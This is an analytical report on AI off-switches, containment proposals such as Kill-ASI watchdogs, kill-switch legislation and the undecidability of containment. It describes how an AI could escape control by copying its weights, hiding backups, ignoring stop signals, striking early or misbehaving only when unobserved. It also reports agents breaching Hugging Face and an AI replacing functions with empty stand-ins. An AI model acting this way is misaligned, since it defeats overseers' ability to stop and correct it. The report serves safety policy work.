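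## Code an AI cannot change, and overwriting the AI's own code

Switching an AI off does not remove a fault or a hostile goal, which will still be there when people restart it unless they overwrite its code and weights. People sometimes confuse the ability to overwrite an AI with read-only code, a separate safeguard that prevents the AI from changing an instruction such as "stop when told to". A read-only chip that always stops a robot on command does not correct the robot's AI, and an AI that people can rewrite at any time may still be able to change its own safety settings.

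### Musk's stop chip

In 2022, Musk proposed a chip for Optimus that would make the robot stop on a spoken command. Quartz reported that nobody would be able to update the chip remotely.

The obvious way to build such a chip is with read-only memory. In the strictest kind, the factory fixes every bit in the chip's wiring, where a connection means 1 and a missing connection means 0. The chip has circuits for reading this wiring but none for changing it, so no program can alter the bits. Ordinary storage that software has marked as protected is much less secure, because other software may be able to remove the mark.

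Read-only memory is most useful in a large fleet. If Tesla could change the stop command in all its robots by sending out an update, so could an AI that took over Tesla's update system. If the command were stored in read-only memory, the AI would have to get somebody to open the robots one at a time.

Tesla would also have to replace the chip to correct a mistake. Suppose it sells a million robots and then discovers that the chip often fails to recognise children's voices. If a technician needs 20 minutes to replace a chip, a million replacements would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for 167 people, not counting travel. A chip that accepts updates only through a cable inside the robot would be cheaper to repair, but a deceived technician or another robot could load the wrong code.

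The memory also protects only what is stored in it. If the microphone feeds the robot's main computer, an AI that controls the computer can keep the command from reaching the chip. If the chip can only send the main computer a stop signal, the AI can ignore it, as it could have in the Siemens trial. A chip with its own microphone and power cut-off would avoid both problems, though cutting the power would make a walking robot fall over. Recognising speech is also harder than detecting a button press, because the chip should react to a frightened person shouting over a vacuum cleaner but not to an actor on television.

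Engineers could also put the AI's weights in read-only memory so that it couldn't change them. But then its owners couldn't improve it either, and the AI might still copy its weights to an ordinary computer and change the copy.

### Why there is no bad line to delete

A programmer can often trace a fault in an ordinary program to a few lines and correct them. A neural network also runs on ordinary code, but most of that code only multiplies and adds numbers. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and a single weight usually contributes to many behaviours.

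Changing a neural network's weights to correct one behaviour can also change others. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs 2a + 3b for inputs a and b. When both inputs are 1, the output is 5, but its makers want 0. They can change the first weight from 2 to −3, since −3 + 3 = 0. But this also changes the output when a is 1 and b is 0, from 2 to −3. In a network with billions of weights, people have more room to change one behaviour while leaving the others nearly alone, but they have to know which weights to change and by how much. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) describes the science of working out what goes on inside these networks as still in its infancy.

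Developers therefore rely on blunter methods, such as resetting the AI to a copy of its weights saved before the fault appeared. If the fault persisted once it appeared, they can find the right copy by testing the middle one, discarding half the series, and repeating, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 copies. But a reset also removes everything useful that the AI has learned since. For example, undoing the training that apparently led OpenAI's models to improvise message boards would also have undone their teamwork. A reset cannot fix a fault that was there from the start, or remove files the AI has left elsewhere, like the material that OpenAI's agents left for later ones in July.

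Retraining keeps more of the AI's abilities. Developers reward the behaviour they want, or give examples of it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time. These adjustments can also change behaviour that nobody thought to test. Developers judge the result by what the AI does, so they may not be able to tell an AI that has stopped misbehaving from one that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is watching.

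Deleting a faulty AI certainly removes the fault from that copy, but the fault may well return if the developers train a replacement on the same data with the same methods. Deletion also destroys the best evidence of what went wrong. Developers can preserve that evidence by locking the weights away, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Kill-ASI proposal

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, want people to be able to erase an artificial superintelligence (ASI) from every computer in the world. They reason that an AI needs power, a processor, communications and memory, but only its memory defines it, because an AI that loses power can restart from its files.

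The design depends on "watchdogs", small separate computers that sit on the connection between a device's main processor and its storage or network. When the main processor tries to load a program, the watchdog calculates a short code from the program's contents and compares it with a list of codes for approved programs. If the code isn't on the list, the watchdog blocks the program. The main processor cannot read or write the watchdog's own software. The watchdog also keeps data and instructions on separate paths, so nothing it inspects can run as a command.

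Unlike Musk's chip, a watchdog could receive updates remotely, over an encrypted link that bypasses the main processor. This makes mistakes much easier to repair, but an AI that obtained the right keys could also send updates. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would keep the keys in separate hardware too. They admit that an AI that helped design the chips could leave a backdoor in them, and they want the designs published so that many experts can look for one.

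Each device would also contain a receiver for a kill signal, which could arrive by radio or over the internet. A deadman switch in the device would act automatically if a regular all-clear message stopped coming, so an AI couldn't save itself by killing the people in charge. The device would then enter a safe mode that its user wouldn't notice. In this mode, it would refuse to run the AI's software and could watch the network for surviving AIs. People could later give a separate order to delete the AI's memory. Older computers and memory sticks would have no receiver, so people would have to refit or destroy them.

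Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also try to keep people from becoming so dependent on the AI that they could not give the order. Any service that a superintelligent AI creates would need a basic version that works without it, so that hospitals and electricity grids could keep running if the AI were lost.

The watchdogs could be worth having even if nobody ever builds a superintelligent AI, since they would also block ordinary viruses. To eradicate an AI, though, the system needs almost perfect coverage. If the world had 20 billion devices and 99.9% of them had working receivers, 20 million would still lack one. Putting similar hardware in every device also creates a new danger, because a flaw could give an attacker access to nearly all of them.

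### Whether the threat would deter an AI

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy hope that the threat of the kill signal would make AIs obey the law, so that people would seldom have to use it. To encourage cooperation, they would let AIs keep backups in protected "shelters", from which people could revive them after a general shutdown.

The threat of erasure can deter an AI that wants to survive, believes the threat, and expects people to carry it out only if it misbehaves. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 60 and erasure at 0, and thinks an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding and would otherwise lead to erasure. Attacking then has an expected value of 30, so cooperating is better. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result.

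| What the AI believes | Value of attacking | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| People will erase it only if it attacks and fails | 30 | 60 |
| There is a 60% chance that people will erase it even if it cooperates | 30 | 24 |
| The same 60% chance, but people will revive it from a shelter (worth 50) | 30 | 54 |
| A hidden backup (worth 50) will survive a failed attack | 65 | 60 |
| Few devices have receivers yet, so an attack would succeed 70% of the time | 70 | 60 |

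The threat of erasure is therefore weakest while people are still installing the system. An AI that expects its chances to get worse every year has a reason to strike early, even if it would have cooperated with people who couldn't erase it. It could also hide a backup, which doesn't require a fight. The shelters reduce the AI's fear of being erased by mistake, provided it trusts people to revive it.

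Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that a threatened AI would try to disable the switch, find its own way to threaten humanity with destruction, or move to technology that people can't reach. They think its easiest option would be to influence politics until people voluntarily gave up the switch. In response, they mainly propose making misconduct hard to hide. People would secretly collect evidence of it and offer pardons for full confessions, but terminate any AI that failed to confess something they already knew about. That would make lying risky for an AI that leaves evidence, but a superintelligent AI might leave none or might work out what people had found.

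They also acknowledge that no software had yet come to understand deterrence on its own, and a threat can't deter an AI that doesn't understand it. Nor would a threat deter an AI that cared only about its goal and had already built a successor to pursue that goal. Deterrence is at best a supplement to being able to stop the AI, and they see it that way too.

### Finding every copy

Stopping or erasing an AI is much easier when people know where it is. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider what governments would need in an emergency. Governments would first have to find out which machines the AI is running on, perhaps by tracing its internet addresses. If it has spread only to a few data centres, shutting it down is fairly simple. If many copies are running on personal computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines),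 finding them all could be impossible.

The more copies of an AI there are, the harder it is to find them all. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding any one copy, independently of the others. They have a 90% chance of finding all of ten copies, but only about a 1-in-23,000 chance of finding all of a thousand. If they erase 99% of the copies and the rest double in number every day, there will be as many copies as before within a week.

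The size of today's largest models makes it harder for an AI to spread copies of itself to other computers. The original GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion weights would take up 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Holding the model in working memory would take 150 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, and slow connections between homes would make it run very badly. But 3.6 terabytes fits on one ordinary hard disk, so people might find all the running copies and still miss a stored one, which could start up later. As algorithms improve, equally capable AIs will need less hardware and have more places to run.

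Barnett and colleagues suggest ways to limit an AI's spread beforehand. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, so that an AI couldn't easily rent computers or earn money. Security experts could look for weaknesses that an AI would use to break into other machines, and governments could ask the public not to help it. Governments could also track shipments of AI chips and gather the chips in a few registered data centres.

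Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to tracking the shipments or monitoring data centres. They rate monitoring consumer computers as low in readiness, meaning that no working prototype exists. So governments already have methods they could use to prepare for an AI that stays in data centres, but very little to use against one that has escaped.

### Shutting down the world's computers

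In a paper for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that would affect everyone and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He considers them only for an AI that threatens people on a vast scale and has spread around the world or soon will.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long and can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can find out without trying it how much equipment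 would survive.

A single explosion produces a field near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that the United States would need about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulses would probably do more damage to power grids than to well-shielded computers. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, the attack might leave people weaker than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

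Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. One approach is to attack the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If those servers stopped working, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But the names are mainly a convenience for people, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Another approach is to get the largest network operators to stop directing traffic, but many of them are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would require disabling over a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. None of these methods would erase the AI, and people would have to coordinate the hunt for remaining copies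 without the internet.

The last option is to release other AI programs. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. Others would search for the AI and remove it. These would be more selective than a nuclear explosion, but they are still speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop such an AI reliably, which makes preventing a crisis all the more important, and that governments need to plan and coordinate before one happens. If people know where the AI is, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than any electromagnetic pulse.

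Officials would have to know what they were fighting before choosing any of these options. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise in which participants played members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. A key need in the exercise was to work out who was behind the attack. Hugging Face had a smaller version of this problem in July, when it announced the break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

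### Suspension or deletion

People who stop a dangerous AI still have to decide whether to delete it. In October 2026, Alexander and Simon argued that the law should prefer suspension, which preserves an AI's weights and current state, to permanent deletion. They call a device that suspends an AI an "off-switch" and one that destroys it a "kill switch".

They are discussing possible future AIs that can reason morally, keep promises, remain the same individual over time and perhaps have feelings. They don't think today's language models qualify, and they take no position on whether anybody should build AIs that would. They suppose that such AIs would have basic rights, including a right to continue existing, which deletion would violate. Suspension would restrict only an AI's freedom, as quarantine restricts a person's, and it might harm the AI less than confinement harms a person, who ages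 and loses part of a lifetime while locked up. Courts that weigh rights against each other look for the least restrictive measure that gives enough protection, so deletion is hard to justify if suspension protects people.

Alexander and Simon would let a trusted AI without rights suspend a dangerous one immediately. A board of people and AIs would then review the case, with someone chosen in advance to speak for the suspended AI. The board would have to repeat the review at set intervals, because a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion. It might order retraining, but Alexander and Simon expect this to be controversial and want courts to examine it very closely, since changing an AI's values by force could amount to brainwashing. They argue that storage is affordable, citing Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists.

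They also argue that suspending an AI is safer than deleting it. An AI that expects deletion has a strong reason to resist, while one that expects people to restart it loses less by giving in. The shelters in the Kill-ASI proposal serve the same purpose. A promise of revival works only if the AI's goal can wait. Russell's coffee robot would still fail to deliver the coffee on time if somebody suspended it until the next day, so the promise wouldn't stop it from disabling its off-switch.

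Critics of AI rights put human safety first. Alexander and Simon name four who worry that rights would get in the way of shutting down a dangerous AI: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. In an essay that Willison quotes, Suleyman calls the prospect of campaigns for AI rights and welfare "a dangerous turn". He wants companies to avoid building AIs that seem conscious.

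Alexander and Simon answer the worry about shutdowns well, because their scheme stops the AI first and holds the hearing afterwards. Their scheme is less convincing about what happens next. They accept that keeping a dangerous AI leaves some risk that it will do harm again. Somebody could steal the stored weights, or the board could release the AI by mistake. A 1% annual chance of either would add up to about 40% over 50 years. That is a very high risk to accept for the option of reviving a superintelligent AI that had already tried to kill people.

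For most AIs that people stop, the risk will be much smaller. Suspension also has advantages even if the AI has no interests. Investigators can study the weights to find out what went wrong, and people who know they can undo a shutdown will be quicker to order one when the warning signs are unclear.

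## The AI Kill Switch Act and who may order a shutdown

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would allow the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill is about off-switches in Alexander and Simon's terms, because a company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights, which would suspend the dangerous AI rather than delete it.

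### Which companies it covers and what they would have to do

The bill covers an AI system if developing it took computing power that would cost over $100 million at American cloud prices. If renting an AI chip costs $2.50 an hour, $100 million would rent 10,000 chips for about five and a half months. The duties apply to any company that offers such a system to others, for instance as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This can include a company that builds its product on somebody else's model. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

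DHS would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year. A fixed threshold would soon miss capable systems. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a company could match a $100 million model a year later for about $17 million.

According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the detailed rules would come from the department's cybersecurity agency. They would have to require each company to be able to

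- stop the system from producing answers or taking actions,
- cut off its users,
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky, and
- shut the system down.

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), also promises a requirement that companies be able to throttle a system by slowing it or rationing its computing power. But the bill's text only requires DHS to consider this, along with disabling a single capability or moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version, so most of the finer adjustments are optional.

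A company would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

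Nothing that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts. Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.

### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would verify this, inspecting the company's premises if necessary, and report to Congress.

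The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company the act covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would ruin it. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, could pay that fine with about 15% of its revenue. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and even a very rich company would find it hard to ignore a court.

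A more surprising weakness in the penalties is that a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could give a company whose switch failed when DHS ordered a shutdown a month to repair it without paying a penalty. Thirty days is reasonable for correcting a faulty report, but far too long when a system is attacking a power grid.

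### Whether it fits the incidents behind it

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by OpenAI's recent breach of Hugging Face and by a government order in June that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI was neither offering to anybody nor earning money from. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more likely to be covered, but the revenue test may exclude it too. If the required $500 million must come from the particular model, a model released in 2026 would fail the test because it earned nothing in 2025. The law would then not cover any new model until at least the following January. DHS could close both gaps when it updates the definitions of companies and systems.

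It would have no such power over the definition of a covered incident, which contains the exclusion for tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal test. It is debatable whether the breach stayed inside that test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had plainly left theirs by the time they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole run was a structured test. The breaches in Irregular's tests raise the same question, since nobody had properly sealed those environments.

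Even if the bill had applied, it would have changed little in July. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and it told the public the day after it discovered that they were responsible, two weeks before a report to DHS would have been due. An earlier report might have been more useful. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board on 27 June. If that had counted as an incident, the company would have had until 12 July, the day after the attack began, to report it.

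The dates help explain the poor fit. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The breach can't have shaped that draft, though it may have hurried the sponsors.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Roll Call reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. The department lifted the restrictions later that month.

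The government has not published the order's legal basis. In an article for Lawfare, Alan Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on export regulations, which let officials impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public comment. He mainly objects that no coherent framework governs when the government may do this or what standard it must meet. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a framework, but it apparently wouldn't cover this case, because all four kinds of incident concern what the AI itself does. People getting around a model's safeguards wouldn't trigger the Act, at least until the AI did enough damage, so the government might still have to use export law.

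### Leaving the switch with the companies

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did so.

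According to A News, Paul said that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay. Paul's question is fair to ask of any bill that doesn't define "advanced" carefully. Lieu's thresholds would exempt nearly all medical software, though they might cover a very large company that built its product on a leading model.

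The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make it easier to act against an unreleased model. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could do this before a product was released or an incident occurred, but someone would have to recognise the risk beforehand, and nobody did in July.

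The European Union's AI Act, an older measure adopted in 2024, divides the responsibility differently. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the person overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include those that help to select job applicants or operate critical infrastructure. The law also lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

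California's SB 1047, also from 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model costing over $100 million to train before they began training it. It covered models in training as well as finished ones, so it would have fitted the Hugging Face breach better than Lieu's bill does. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) reports that in September he ordered state agencies to study how California could persuade or require developers to build emergency stops.

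| Law or bill | What it covers | Who decides on a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems on the market that cost over $100 million to train | The company or DHS |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Advanced models sold in the United States | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | A company's AI development | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
| EU AI Act, stop requirement | Systems with high-risk uses | The person overseeing the system |
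| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models that cost over $100 million, in training or in use | The developer |

### Whether a company would stop in time

The best argument for giving the government a switch is that a company may hesitate to stop a profitable system. Világgazdaság argues that leaving the switch with developers entrusts the last safeguard to firms racing each other to build more powerful models.

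A company can have a financial reason to delay shutting down a dangerous system. Suppose a week's shutdown would cost it $500 million, and it sees a 2% chance that the system is about to cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the system ought to be stopped. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $400 million, and it does better to keep the system running.

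OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily stopped some work this year, which is some evidence of restraint. But they mostly paused tests and training, which costs less at first than withdrawing a product from paying customers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports Lieu's bill, expects that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. If he is right, developers have a good reason to build the switch even without a law, and the case for a law depends more on the government's power to order its use.

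Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Kennedy's bill would also require that ability, so the result doesn't show that voters want the government to control the switch.

Officials may also hesitate. President Trump, whose appointee would issue the orders, has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". But under Lieu's bill the company could still stop its system itself. If a company would stop a dangerous system 70% of the time and DHS, judging independently, would do so 60% of the time, at least one of them would act in 88% of cases. False alarms would also become more common. If each would wrongly stop a harmless system 5% of the time, at least one would do so nearly 10% of the time. In practice their judgements would not be independent, because DHS would get much of its information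 from the company.

### What to shut off, and on what evidence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October 2026 Lawfare article on the wider debate over kill switches, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified.

The effect of a shutdown depends on where the AI is running. A company can stop a model on its own servers or cut off customers who reach it over the internet. It can't do much about a model whose weights it has published, because other people run their own copies. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI is already on phones, laptops and networks, and that people would have to find all of it first. Lieu's bill is narrower than her objection suggests, since it concerns large systems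 that companies offer as a service. DHS would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updated the definitions, but changing the definitions wouldn't let a company switch off copies on other people's computers.

Deciding whether the evidence justifies a shutdown is a harder problem. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A plant's engineers can set a pressure limit in advance. Some of the bill's triggers, such as ten deaths, are nearly as clear. But to find that an AI had concealed an intention, officials would have to establish that it had one, and the bill sets no standard of proof.

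The loss-of-control trigger is so broad that it could apply almost every day. For example, Claude was arguably pursuing a goal nobody had intended when it replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins while translating Bun. Anthropic's monitor blocks over 21,000 of every billion actions on its most-used internal platform. Most of those are presumably minor, but if even 1% counted as incidents, the company would have to send DHS more than 200 reports for each billion actions, and officials could easily miss a serious one among them.

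An order requires an incident that "has occurred". The bill mentions credible risk only in the part about rules that DHS must consider, although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another supporter, describes it as empowering the government to act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. The requirement for a past incident is less restrictive than it sounds, because concealment and resistance to shutdown count as incidents even if nobody has been harmed. An AI could therefore face an order for hiding something before it hurt anyone, but only if the concealment was detected.

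### Hospitals and firms that depend on the system

Supporters and critics agree that a shutdown could harm the people who rely on the AI. The bill would require DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the incident. An official could therefore comply with the text by considering how badly the AI had behaved, without considering how many hospitals were using it.

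The June order concerned foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access, and NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* says that the order cut off the United Kingdom without warning. Lieu's bill would require companies to notify users only after an order, and only where practicable.

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt work overnight, and could do economic harm if officials used the power too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller firms to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on a single model. But he thinks a switch would set a useful minimum standard for emergencies.

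Switching to a competitor may not work for every customer. Suppose two companies each serve half the market and run at 80% of their capacity. If one shuts down, the other has room for only a quarter of its rival's customers, so someone has to decide which customers to serve first, such as whether a hospital gets priority over an advertising agency. An earlier version of the same model could run on the freed hardware, but it is safe only if it lacks the fault. This is a good reason for DHS to make the bill's optional provision on backups compulsory.

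Customers might also want their own switch. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's technology chief should shut down AI that is part of a company's software. The European approach lets the customer's staff stop one system without affecting anyone else. This works better when the problem is confined to one hospital, but it is too slow if the same model is causing problems in a thousand places.

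### How officials or attackers could misuse the power

A government that could shut down a company's main product could use the threat to demand something else. The worry has some basis, since the government tried earlier in 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein calls that attempt legally dubious, though he thinks the June order had at least a plausible legal framework.

Lieu's bill has some protections against abuse. The secretary has to consult two other officials, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company sues. But the first appeal goes to the person who gave the order, and the secretary can let it fail by not answering. By then the company may have been offline for a week. A company that earns $50 billion a year would lose about $960 million in that time. The order also has no expiry date, and nearly any company could meet the loss-of-control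 trigger. Together, these give an unscrupulous secretary a great deal of leverage. Congress could reduce it by making orders lapse after a few days unless a judge extended them.

A commentary in CyberScoop objects that a mandatory kill switch is a backdoor that attackers will exploit, and compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that would have let the US government decode private communications. The comparison is only partly fair, because government agencies would have held the Clipper Chip's keys, whereas under Lieu's bill the company would operate the switch on orders from DHS. But whoever operates it, a control that can stop a system for every customer at once is an attractive target, and a hostile country might prefer triggering a false shutdown during a crisis to building a rogue AI.

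The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further in its title. It opens with a scenario in which an AI has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out of its servers. It dismisses such scenarios as science fiction, though the possibility of an AI gaining control of servers has been harder to dismiss since July.

A national switch would also do nothing about AIs built elsewhere. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a national switch in September. Its title refers to the objection that the superintelligent AIs would come from the United States. That objection is much weaker in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

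### Where the bills stand

As of 26 November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session between November's elections and 3 January, when this Congress ends and unfinished bills lapse. He told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that this was possible. Nine days later, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. But Republicans control the House until January, and Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation.

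Kennedy's bill has made no reported progress since Paul's objection. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. The FRONTIER Act is now part of a separate dispute over whether federal rules should override state ones. Its original text would have barred states from imposing some new duties on AI developers. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep more protective state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

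If the lame-duck push fails, Lieu can reintroduce his bill in a friendlier House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats won at least 259 seats there and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome opposition, so he would need at least four Republicans, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

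## The proof that containment cannot be complete, and the case for layers

A law can require companies to keep a working off-switch, but somebody still has to know when to use it. Ideally, a program would inspect any AI before it ran and always report correctly whether it would harm anyone. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues circulated in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021, proves that nobody can write such a program. The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the title suggests.

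### Programs that never finish

The proof builds on a result about whether computer programs finish. A program that counts to ten finishes, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to stop, runs forever. It is harder to tell with a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since 1742 that no such number exists, but none has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program would stop. Running the program may not settle the question, because if it is still going after a year, it might stop the next day.

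The halting problem is to find one method that correctly reports, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose somebody claims to have written a perfect checker. A programmer can put a copy of it inside a new program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program runs forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

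*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that uses the same trick. It contains a copy of the program that people use to verify AIs, and it misbehaves on at least one input if that program approves it. Even if nobody builds this AI, the fact that it could be built shows that the program is not always right.

### From halting to harm

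Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would also solve the halting problem. Their argument has five steps:

1. Suppose there is a detector, Harm(R, D), that always reports correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. It gets to the harmful part only if T finishes.
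4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever. Applying the detector to HaltHarm reveals which of these is true.
5. This works for every T and I, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there is no such detector.

For example, T could be a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. HaltHarm would then cause harm only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and remains unproven, is false. A perfect detector of harm would therefore have to determine whether the conjecture is true.

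Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from detecting harm to containing an AI. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligent AI could run any program that a general-purpose computer can, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. It follows that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

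### What the proof leaves open

The proof depends on a definition of containment that requires the keepers to allow every harmless run. It rules out a checker that always gives an answer, never approves a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. Keepers who care most about safety can accept rejecting some harmless programs and refuse to run anything they can't verify. No harmful program will then get past them as long as their verifications are correct, though they may have to reject most of the programs they want.

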